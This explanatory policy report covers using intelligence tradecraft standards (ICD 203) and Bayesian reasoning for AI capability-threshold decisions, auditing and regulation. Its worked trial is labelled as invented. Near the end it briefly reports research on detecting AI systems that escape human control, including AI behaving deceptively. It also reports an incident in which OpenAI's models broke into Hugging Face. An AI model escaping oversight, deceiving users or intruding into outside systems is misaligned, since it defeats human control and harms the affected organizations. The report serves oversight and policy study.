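The model's measured effect is less than a doubling, but the groups are small. To see how far luck could have moved the ratio, statisticians work with its logarithm, which is 0.56. The standard error, a measure of how much that figure would vary from one trial to the next, is:

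√(1/14 − 1/40 + 1/8 − 1/40) ≈ 0.38

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate and converting back gives a 95% range of about 0.83 to 3.7. The result is compatible with a model that slightly lowers people's success rate and with one that nearly quadruples it.

The company needs the probability that the true ratio is at least 2. Strictly, a 95% range of this kind doesn't provide that, because the 95% is how often the method captures the true value across trials, not the chance that this particular range contains it. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* (Stephens, 2023) shows that the two coincide, at least approximately, if we assume that all plausible values were about equally likely before the trial. Statisticians call an assumption about what was likely beforehand a prior, and this one a flat prior.

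With a flat prior on the logarithm, the possible true values form a bell curve centred on 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.38. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, which is about 0.35 standard deviations above the centre. About 36% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the model has about a 36% chance of having crossed the threshold. On the scale in ICD 203, that is "unlikely" (20–45%).

The figure is sensitive to small changes in the data. If 7 people had succeeded without the model instead of 8, the ratio would have been exactly 2 and the probability 50%. The threshold's wording matters about as much. If the threshold had been a doubling of the *odds*, the same 14 and 8 would have given an odds ratio of 2.15 and a probability of about 56%, which is "likely".

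### Where the 36% starts from

The flat prior is convenient but hard to defend as a description of what anyone believed before the trial, because it treats a hundredfold effect as just as plausible as no effect. Van Zwet (2018) argues in *A default prior for regression coefficients* that the flat prior therefore exaggerates effects. His proposed default for medical and social research is a bell curve centred on no effect, with a standard deviation equal to the trial's standard error. He found that it fitted 576 results from 50 medical papers reasonably well. With his prior, the 36% falls to about 6%.

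That is probably too sceptical for this company, which knows more about its subject than a default reflects. It could start instead from the real laboratory trial's pooled estimate of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). A rough calculation that treats this range as another bell curve changes the probability to 14%. The estimate comes from mid-2025 models, so it may be too low for a newer one.

Erring on the side of caution is a poor reason for a company to prefer the flat prior. As with the Iraq estimate, caution belongs in the decision, and a company that also builds it into the probability counts it twice.

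It is better to publish the answer under more than one prior, as some medical researchers do. *Perioperative haemodynamic therapy for major gastrointestinal surgery* re-examines a surgical trial and reports a 96.9% probability that the treatment reduced complications and deaths under a flat prior, and 99.5% under one based on earlier evidence. The choice of prior hardly mattered there, but it matters a great deal in the invented trial. The company uses the flat prior for its main figure because it is the easiest to reproduce, and prints the results under the other two priors beside it.

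### Adding what the experts found

The company also asks two outside biologists to test the model on different tasks. They report that it catches beginners' mistakes about as well as a good laboratory supervisor. The company's assessors judge that the biologists would be twice as likely to report this if the model had crossed the threshold as if it had not.

Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, describes how the CIA tested this kind of updating on past crises and incoming reports. Analysts did not say how likely war was. They judged only how much likelier each new piece of evidence would be if war were coming, and a machine did the multiplication:

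new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio is 2. A probability of 36% is odds of 0.36 to 0.64, or about 0.57.

0.57 × 2 = 1.14

1.14 ÷ (1 + 1.14) ≈ 53%

The crossing is now a "roughly even chance" (45–55%).

This step is legitimate only if the experts learned something the trial had not already shown. Suppose they had only read the trial results and concluded that the model was a big help. Given the same 14 and 8, they would have written the same thing whether or not the true ratio was above 2, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 36%. If the company instead counted three such experts at a factor of 2 each, it would reach 82% without any new observation.

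People make this mistake even when they can see the overlap. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, gave 80 people cases in which a second investigator either had or had not read the first one's report. When asked directly, participants recognized that the second report depended on the first, but their probability estimates mostly failed to account for it.

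Overlap can also be partial. Experts who read the participants' chat transcripts would see things that the success counts leave out, so their finding might get a factor between 1 and 2. To set it, the assessors would have to estimate how much the finding adds for someone who already knows the trial result. With a dozen overlapping tests, this is hard to do by hand. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that show, with probabilities, how each uncertain quantity depends on the others.

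### A second team

A second team accepts the threshold, the trial and the flat prior, but thinks the experts' finding is only 1.5 times as likely if the model has crossed the threshold as if it has not.

0.57 × 1.5 ≈ 0.86

0.86 ÷ (1 + 0.86) ≈ 46%

The first team's answer is 53% and the second's is 46%, and the whole difference comes from one number. According to Zlotnick, defenders of the CIA's method argued that analysts disagree just as much when they write in words, but the disagreement is harder to see.

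The teams can check their difference against the biologists' track record. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific* (2024), a paper on forensic evidence, examines how people who receive an expert's opinion can work out their own likelihood ratio from data on the expert's past performance. Suppose the two biologists had assessed 20 earlier models, and later trials settled which ones had crossed the threshold. If they had reported the same thing about 8 of the 10 that crossed and 4 of the 10 that did not, the ratio would be 2. With 6 instead of 8, it would be 1.5. Twenty models could not settle which team was right, but the teams would at least be arguing about a record that both could examine.

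The table gives the probability of a crossing for each prior and each treatment of the experts' finding.

| Prior | Trial only | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 36% | 46% | 53% |
| Based on the 2025 laboratory trial | 14% | 20% | 24% |
| van Zwet's default | 6% | 9% | 12% |

The choice of prior changes the answer far more than the disagreement about the experts does. A company that published only the two teams' figures would mislead readers about how settled the matter was.

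### Confidence

The company has low confidence in its estimate. The invented trial was well run but small, and the final figure depends on an assumed prior and a likelihood ratio set by judgment.

More evidence could raise confidence while lowering the probability of a true doubling. If the company had tested 800 people and found the same success rates, the 95% range would have been about 1.4 to 2.2, and the probability based on the trial alone would have dropped from 36% to about 13%.

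### When to act

The company can make two mistakes. It can put safeguards on a model that does not need them, at a cost of C, or leave them off a model that does, at a cost of L. If the probability of a crossing is *p*, the expected cost of applying the safeguards is (1 − *p*) × C, and the expected cost of leaving them off is *p* × L. Applying them is the better choice when:

*p* > C ÷ (C + L)

The company judges that missing a real crossing would be nine times as bad as adding needless safeguards. It therefore adds safeguards when the probability of a crossing is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Both teams' estimates are far above 10%, as is the 36% from the trial alone. Even a crossing rated "unlikely" in the official vocabulary triggers the safeguards.

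Under an older Anthropic policy, which Stelling and colleagues quote, the company's leaders decided whether it had sufficiently established that "we are unlikely to reach the Capability Threshold". Anthropic gave no number for "unlikely". If it had used the word in the ICD 203 sense, a model with a 36% chance of being past the threshold could have gone without the stronger safeguards.

The obvious difficulty is that nobody can measure L. Doctors have the same problem when they decide whether to treat an uncertain illness. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, suggest turning the formula round. Instead of calculating the costs first, the doctor takes the probability and asks how lopsided the costs would have to be:

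L ÷ C = (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

In one case, Nixon and colleagues consider a patient with a 6% chance of developing a symptomatic infection. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat is at least about 16 times as bad as treating needlessly, and they think it is not.

An auditor can use the same formula on a company that declines to act. At 36%, leaving off the safeguards makes sense only if missing a crossing is less than about 1.75 times as bad as adding needless safeguards, a claim few companies would want to defend in public. (The match with the trial's ratio is a coincidence.)

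The two teams' disagreement doesn't affect this decision, but it could affect others. If the company thought both mistakes equally bad, the line would be 50%, and only the first team would call for safeguards. With van Zwet's prior and the line at 10%, the teams would split again, with estimates of 12% and 9%.

The rule assumes a choice between acting and not acting, but a real company could also limit access or run another trial. L should include only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If the safeguards would stop half of the attacks, L roughly halves and the line rises to about 18%.

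### Which inputs are value choices

Better evidence could improve the estimate of the true ratio, the prior and the likelihood ratio for the experts' finding. It could not show that a doubling is the right threshold, and someone who cares about the number of capable attackers might prefer a limit on the success rate itself. It also could not settle the nine-to-one ratio of costs, which depends partly on forecasts of harm but also on how one weighs a small chance of many deaths against certain losses to the company and to legitimate researchers. The company's own profits are at stake, while the lives at risk are mostly other people's, so an auditor should know who chose the ratio and when.

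### The record

As ODNI requires, the record below states what would change the judgement and how it differs from the last one. It describes sources with short facts instead of letter grades. Hong and colleagues are a good model for the files at the end. They registered their plan before the trial began and published their analysis code. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using a public source of random numbers, so nobody could alter the assignment unnoticed.

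| Item | Entry (all details invented) |
|---|---|
| Question | Do people with basic biology training succeed at the stand-in tasks at least twice as often with the model as with the internet and no AI? |
| Likelihood | Roughly even chance (53%). |
| Confidence | Low. The trial was small, and the answer depends heavily on the prior. |
| Trial | 14 of 40 succeeded with the model and 8 of 40 without. Ratio 1.75 (95% range 0.83–3.7). An outside laboratory ran the trial and we paid for it. Participants used the final model with its safeguards off. |
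| Expert finding | Two outside biologists found that the model catches beginners' mistakes well. They used different tasks and had not seen the trial results. Likelihood ratio: 2, our judgement. |
| Main assumptions | Flat prior on the logarithm of the ratio. With a prior based on the 2025 laboratory trial, the answer is 24%. With van Zwet's default, it is 12%. We also assume that the stand-in tasks resemble the dangerous ones, which the trial did not test. |
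| Disagreement | A second team used a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and reached 46%. It accepted everything else. |
| Rival explanations | Luck: on the trial alone, there is a 7% chance that the model gives no help or does harm. Poor use: participants had four hours of training with the model, so skilled users might gain more. Effort: participants knew which group they were in, and those with the model may have tried harder. |
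| What would change the judgement | A second trial of the same size. If 10 succeed with the model and 8 without, the probability from the two trials together falls to about 15%. If 18 and 8 succeed, it rises to 50%. Both figures leave out the expert finding. |
| Change from last time | We put the previous model at 15%. The threshold, prior and tasks are the same. The trial result and the expert finding are new. |
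| Decision | Apply the safeguards. We act above 10%. |
| Value choices | The board chose a doubling as the threshold. The chief executive set the cost of a missed crossing at nine times the cost of needless safeguards. Both did so before the trial. |
| Files | Registered plan, group assignments, anonymous results and analysis code. The auditor can read the experts' transcripts at our office, because they contain hazardous details. |

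## Whether reviewers agree, and who can check them

In the invented determination, the two teams could trace their disagreement to one number that both had written down. Most of what ICD 203 requires is harder to compare, because a reviewer has to judge whether a company described its sources properly or argued clearly, and two reviewers may judge the same document differently. The directive dates from 2007, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies started measuring how much reviewers disagree until about a decade later.

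### How far raters agree

ODNI staff review finished analysis with a scoring guide based on the nine tradecraft standards. On eight of the standards, raters choose between poor (0), fair (1), good (2) and excellent (3). Two raters agree on a joint evaluation and a third checks it, according to *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (van Gelder, 2019). Van Gelder belongs to an Australian research group that has tested the guide. The guide is 26 pages long and apparently not public.

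*Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) describes the group's main test, in which 15 people used a slightly simplified version of the guide to score 64 reports responding to made-up intelligence problems. The raters had humanities research degrees, or were working towards them, and had experience marking essays. After two hours of training, they worked separately for four days.

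The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. The figure is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the reports, rather than from differences between raters or chance. By convention, anything below 0.40 is poor and anything from 0.60 to 0.74 is good.

| Number of raters averaged | Agreement | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 | 0.268–0.495 |
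| 2 | 0.498 | 0.196–0.799 |
| 3 | 0.608 | 0.416–0.800 |
| 15 | 0.897 | 0.846–0.936 |

A single rater's score therefore depended more on the rater and on chance than on the report. Averaging helps because one person's harshness partly cancels another's leniency. If *r* is the agreement for one rater, a standard formula predicts the agreement for the average of *k* raters:

*k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

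For three raters this gives 3 × 0.366 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.366), or about 0.63, close to the 0.61 that the researchers measured. Each extra rater adds less than the one before, and by the same formula it would take about seven raters to reach 0.8.

Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters. In their study, raters disagreed so much about the use of charts and other visual material that dropping that standard raised the agreement of three raters to 0.759, almost as high as six raters reached with it included.

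The results may not carry over to professionals. Experienced reviewers might agree more, but real reports are harder to judge than answers to self-contained puzzles. ODNI's raters also discuss their scores, whereas the researchers only averaged their raters' scores.

Training probably helps, although the evidence is thin. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, describes two smaller experiments. In the first, 41 students scored reports without training, and agreement among three raters was 0.29. In the second, other students first spent 45 minutes scoring a practice report in small groups. Their agreement was 0.61, but that figure covers only ten reports, and the 95% ranges for both figures include zero. Even after the exercise, the students disagreed substantially about the description of sources, the accuracy of judgements and the logic, which matter more to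 a threshold determination than most of the other standards.

The result also depended on how the researchers weighted the scores. It fell from 0.61 to 0.49 when they gave evidence and reasoning more weight than communication. An AI company or auditor using such a guide would have to set the weights beforehand.

### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Raters can agree and still reward the wrong qualities. In the 2019 study, raters complained of "box-ticking", because the guide gave marks for including something even when it was done badly. One thought the guide "rewarded just putting headings and separating information". Another said a report could score very well without answering its question. Reports could also lose marks for explaining a probability badly, while reports that gave a probability with no explanation still counted as fair.

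Van Gelder points out that adding up the scores makes every standard optional, since a report with terrible logic can make up the marks elsewhere. He prefers rules that set a minimum for the essentials. For a threshold determination, a sensible rule would be to fail any record that doesn't define the threshold, however good its charts are. He also suggests that reviewers could start from full marks and deduct for specific faults, which takes less work than checking for every virtue. An auditor with two weeks to review a 200-page risk report might prefer this method.

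None of these figures measures how often two teams would reach the same determination. The raters scored how well a report was reasoned, and two teams could both rate a record excellent but disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. Testing repeatability directly would mean giving two teams the same evidence and rules and comparing their answers. No such experiment appears to be public. The closest real case is METR's review of Anthropic's July models, where most researchers on both sides leaned the same way but at least one METR researcher did not.

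### Whether the methods improve analysis

In the 2016 RAND paper *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that none of the agencies they looked at routinely measured whether techniques such as analysis of competing hypotheses worked. Agencies did score samples of their reports for quality, but this scoring did not assess whether the analysis had been accurate.

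The earlier experiments had mixed results. In two experiments from 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. Other research found that appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in their existing view. Artner and colleagues also read a small sample of intelligence publications and found that those using structured techniques considered a broader range of outcomes. The techniques may have caused this, or analysts may use them mostly in longer papers on uncertain subjects.

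Experiments published since then on analysis of competing hypotheses were mostly disappointing, and there is still no good public evidence that following ICD 203 makes judgements more accurate. The main reason to use it on AI thresholds is therefore that it would make judgements easier to check.

Even agencies that must follow ICD 203 can neglect it. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) found that new analysts at four military intelligence organizations had received no training in the directive during the pandemic. One of the four, US Cyber Command, had held none of its voluntary review boards since March 2020. An AI company under pressure to release a model could drop a voluntary review just as easily.

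### Earlier attempts to apply the standards to AI

In 2019 a group sponsored by the US government turned ICD 203 into a checklist for AI systems, the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST). *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) describes how users rate a system from 0 to 3 on each of the nine standards, much as they would rate a human analyst. A program that summarizes documents would score well on separating information from judgement if it linked each summary to the reports behind it, and badly on analysis of alternatives if it offered only one reading of unclear material. The paper's three examples are hypothetical, so they show what the ratings mean but not whether the ratings are useful.

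Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested the scorecard with 146 airport security officers and 23 intelligence analysts. The officers used a program that compares faces with identity photos, and the analysts used one that summarizes news reports. The researchers built two versions of each program, one designed to score well on the scorecard and one to score badly, and randomly assigned participants to one or the other.

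| | Face matching, high version | Face matching, low version | Summaries, high version | Summaries, low version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard total (9–36) | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| Trust on one questionnaire | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | 2.82 for the written report | 3.33 for the written report |

People who gave a program a higher score also tended to trust it more, though part of this link may be that people who like a program rate it highly on every questionnaire. But neither difference in performance was statistically significant, and the analysts with the better-scoring program wrote slightly worse reports. The officers with the better-scoring version took longer on each pair of faces.

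More trust without better performance is worrying for anyone hoping to use tradecraft standards as a safeguard. The face-matching program was right only about 60% of the time on the difficult pairs, so extra trust in it there could do harm. *PADTHAI-MM* (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024) later built a design method on the scorecard, but its evidence on performance comes from the same 23 analysts.

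*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a newer paper, proposes using intelligence methods to look for AI systems that have escaped human control. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists and listed twelve kinds of trace that such a system might leave, including conversations in which users report an AI behaving deceptively and unexpected network traffic to the companies that run large models. The paper recommends flexible thinking of the kind taught in CIA handbooks, such as checking key assumptions and comparing rival hypotheses.

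Bollinger and colleagues call their methods exploratory and say that no confirmed incident existed to test them on. A month after they published, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. That incident would be an obvious test case.

These projects either rate an AI program or track what it does in the world. None applies the standards to a company's judgement about its own model. Nor does the US Air Force research question in Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, which is about intelligence summaries written by language models. As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have publicly adopted ICD 203, or equivalent rules, to decide whether its models have reached a capability threshold.

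### What an auditor would need

A company could adopt the standards and still grade itself. A real audit requires an outsider who can see the evidence, is free to publish an unwelcome result, and does not depend on the company. The company must also face some consequence if its determination turns out to be careless or dishonest. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best-documented attempt so far, and it only partly met these conditions.

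Anthropic could decline METR's requests for particular evidence. An auditor who is refused evidence has no way to know whether it is harmless, and is in a position a little like that of the US officers who could not question Curveball.

In May, Anthropic could veto publication of METR's reviews. The terms had improved by November, when Anthropic could redact evidence but not METR's main conclusions about risk. Even if a veto is never used, reviewers who know about it may soften their criticism to avoid a dispute.

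Bollinger and colleagues say that any outside monitor practically needs gifts such as the free model use that METR accepted, but they want written agreements to stop such gifts from influencing what the monitor studies or publishes. They would also limit the share of funding from any one source and treat company money that arrives through a foundation as cautiously as a direct payment.

Even a reviewer that takes no money from a company has a reason to be agreeable if the company chose it and can choose a different one next year. METR also could not overturn Anthropic's determination or penalize the company, so any consequence had to come from bad publicity or the law.

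### California's penalty for broken promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses its capability thresholds and how it uses outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit.

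The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity. The laboratory trial of novices cost $1.9 million, so a company that had promised such a trial could save more by skipping it than it would lose from one maximum penalty. Bad publicity and repeated violations could add to the loss, but the fine alone would have little effect on a company the size of OpenAI or Anthropic.

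A bigger weakness is that the law holds companies to whatever they have written, which gives them a reason to write vaguely. If a company promises safeguards for any model that doubles novices' success rate, a prosecutor can compare the promise with the trial results. It is much harder to prove that a company ignored "meaningful" uplift. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex met the same difficulty after OpenAI called its wording ambiguous.

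SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A written likelihood would make this rule easier to enforce, because an investigator could compare what staff believed with what the company told the public. Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe and justify the redactions where they can and keep the full text for five years.

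### The European Commission's powers

The European Union can impose much larger penalties. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

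The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to show companies how to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed while Meta refused. Signatories have to define measurable risk tiers, and "meaningful uplift" alone would probably not meet that requirement. For each model covered by the safety rules, they send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This report resembles what ICD 203 requires of an analyst, although the code does not require the directive's separate statements of likelihood and confidence.

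The code also requires evaluations by qualified, independent outside evaluators. A company can skip them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searched properly and found nobody suitable. After release, the company must give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

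These rules come closer to an audit than California's, because the Commission can obtain the evidence and punish a company that breaks the law. The public sees much less, because companies send their full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where that is needed to deal with the risk. An outsider may therefore know that the Commission accepted a determination but not why. The Commission has held these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it will use them when thresholds are disputed.

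### Dressing up a decision

A company that has already decided to release a model could still write an impressive record. It would list and reject rival explanations, describe the sources and give a probability on the side of the threshold that allowed release. The raters' complaints about box-ticking suggest that reviewers might rate such a record highly. War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* adds that general methods cannot replace expertise, because they do not help an analyst understand how much weight to give a piece of evidence.

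In the worked determination, the most sceptical prior and the lower weight for the experts' finding together put the model just under the 10% line for safeguards. A company that wanted to avoid the safeguards could easily choose both after seeing the results, and someone could honestly defend either choice.

But an auditor who had the record could redo the calculation with the flat prior and the higher weight, and would get 53%. The auditor could also check whether the company registered its prior before the trial, and compare that prior with the one the company used for its last model. If the company writes only "We could not rule it out", the auditor has no figures to recalculate or compare.

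The two clearest corrections to Anthropic's account in 2026 depended on records of this kind. METR could object to the claim about all 16 staff because it had summaries of the follow-up conversations, and it could calculate the 1.97 figure because Anthropic had given it the underlying numbers. Anthropic's public wording alone did not reveal the problem in either case.

This answers the objection well only if someone outside the company reads the record. Salehi and colleagues found that a system designed to meet the standards can earn more trust without helping people do better work. A company that adopted the format but kept its records private might gain the same kind of trust with very little risk of being caught out.

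## Risk limits, reporting rules and safety cases as other remedies

An auditor with a complete ICD 203 record could redo a company's reasoning, but the company would still have chosen the threshold and designed most of the tests. Other researchers have tried to address those choices more directly. Some want companies to set a limit on the risk itself, some want a common standard for reporting tests, and some want companies to write a full argument that a model is safe, which engineers call a safety case.

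The UK government has suggested that thresholds should be specific enough that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them (quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*). This goal suits all of these proposals.

### A limit on the risk itself

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose that companies state how much harm they will accept and how likely it may be:

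probability of harm at or above severity *S* in a given period ≤ limit

For harms that already happen without AI, such as cyberattacks, they would usually apply the limit to the increase that AI causes. They measure the increase in percentage points, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

Other industries already have such limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should be no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

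A risk limit would define "meaningful uplift" as enough uplift to push the risk over the limit. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first set the limit, then model how an ability could lead to harm and find the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high. They observed in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a model could cause a disaster, not how likely it was to do so. The later "cannot rule out" statements also fail to address likelihood.

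The forecasters who predicted the results of the laboratory trial of novices also gave estimates that a company could use for this. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine various results from a 2026 repeat of the trial and, for each, to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage.

| Novices who finish the tasks with AI | Median estimate of the outbreak risk |
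|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Suppose a company decides that AI may add at most half a percentage point to the 0.3%. The limit is then 0.8%, which lies between the last two rows:

25 + (0.8 − 0.7) ÷ (1.3 − 0.7) × 25 ≈ 29

The company's capability threshold would be the point at which 29% of novices can finish the tasks using the model. This assumes that the risk rises in a straight line between the two answers and that one company's model causes the whole increase. Still, an outsider could see how the company arrived at 29%, which isn't possible with a word like "meaningful".

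The forecasters disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's answers, although some may simply have moved towards the group. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warn in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare disasters may produce a very broad range instead of a clear threshold.

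### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

An earlier survey shows how quickly problems can arise with such estimates. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The table gives the median expert's answers for 2028, from the summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

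| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on SecureBio's virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with closed models, safeguards that are hard to evade, and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The median participant expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, before the study came out. By the experts' figures, a company with a 1% limit might have exceeded it without anyone noticing.

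There is also reason to doubt forecasts of what would follow if a model passed a test, although people can be right about that even if they misjudge when it will pass. The forecasters in the laboratory study gave their first estimates after o3 had passed the virology test, and their median was still 0.3%, not 1.5%. They were a different group with a slightly different definition of the disaster, and companies had added safeguards by then. The forecasters may also have thought the test mattered less than the earlier experts had assumed.

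The two surveys' estimates are also hard to reconcile. The first group thought success on a written test would multiply the risk by five, while the second thought a fivefold improvement in real laboratory work would only about double it, even though one would expect the laboratory result to matter more.

Readers can at least see where an estimate comes from if the model behind it has explicit steps. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgement to estimate what would happen if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan attacks. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, equivalent to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year.

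### The cost of a risk limit

A survey costs less than a laboratory trial, but choosing the limit is hard. Koessler and colleagues found limits in other industries and countries ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year for accidents that kill 1,000 people. An AI company could therefore defend almost any limit by choosing which regulator to cite. Koessler and colleagues think governments have the best claim to set the limit. They add that companies already choose one implicitly whenever they release a model.

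A risk limit doesn't define the baseline either, so risk could still rise gradually if each company counted its rivals' expected models as part of it. A one-year limit may also leave out a weapon that takes several years to develop.

The main weakness of risk limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, and a company near its limit has a reason to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors evaluate each step, such as acquiring a pathogen, growing it and releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the overall estimate. They also recommend that, for now, risk limits inform decisions but not determine them.

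A risk limit would fill a gap in ICD 203, which does not specify how much risk justifies action. The directive would also require a statement of confidence beside each estimate, and with a 200-fold range that confidence would have to be low. The directive's vocabulary is too coarse for probabilities this small. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a better scale for rare events. It adapts a method from nuclear power and spaceflight in which assessors choose a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, and record their assumptions.

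The two approaches conflict if the same people do both jobs, because a fixed limit gives analysts a reason to keep their estimates below it. Staff who want to release the model should therefore not estimate its risk.

### A network for phishing

Jackson and colleagues also want thresholds based on risk, but they focus on how a company can turn test results into a probability. They demonstrate Bayesian networks on phishing. AI can make phishing messages more convincing, better targeted and more numerous, while defenders can use AI to block them. The researchers turn these effects into variables that a company can measure, then combine them into a risk estimate.

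In a small example network with invented numbers, there is a 60% chance that a model can write personalized messages in bulk. If it can, there is a 50% chance that successful phishing doubles within a year. If it cannot, the chance is 10%.

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34%

If a test shows that the model can write the messages, the estimate rises to 50%. If better email filters instead cut the 50% in the formula to 20%, the estimate falls to 16%. Someone who thinks 34% is too high can say which of the three inputs is wrong.

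This suits ICD 203, because the company can label each input as a measurement, an assumption or a judgement. But the number of inputs grows fast. If an outcome depends on five yes-or-no factors, a full table needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination, and many of them will be guesses. Readers may also trust the diagram more than those guesses justify.

Cybersecurity is a better place to try this than biology because attacks happen often enough to provide data, but they also change quickly. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited skills who used an AI coding agent against 17 organizations in a single month in early 2025. By that November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in its attacks. A network built around the human operator as the main bottleneck would have needed a new structure as well as new numbers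 within the year. Jackson and colleagues don't propose a definitive threshold, so a company using their method would still have to choose one.

### STREAM and the missing details

A risk estimate depends on the tests behind it, and outsiders often can't tell how a company ran them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for what a company should disclose about its chemical and biological tests. The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for a model. The criteria fall into six groups, most of which correspond closely to something in ICD 203.

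| What the company should disclose | Closest requirement in ICD 203 |
|---|---|
| Which attacker and ability the test concerns, what scores would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question | Relevance to the reader |
| How many questions there were, who wrote them and how the marking worked | Quality of sources and methods |
| Which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards, and how they brought out its best performance | Quality of sources and methods |
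| Typical scores, margins of error and the number of runs | Uncertainty |
| How well people did on the test, and who they were | Quality of sources and methods |
| What results would have changed the conclusion, how long staff had to interpret them, and who disagreed | Alternatives, timeliness and disagreement |

A report gets one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it, and nothing otherwise. The company can withhold dangerous details if it shows them to an independent body that vouches for them in the report.

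Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 managed at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. If a company had copied the best practice from all three, it would have at least partly met 16 of 23. (Some of the 28 are alternatives, so no test can meet them all.)

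OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, so a reader would have seen no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, where they have to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used but did not explain how the format might affect the scores. SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

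Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. However, the experts took the virology test in a harder format than Gemini did.

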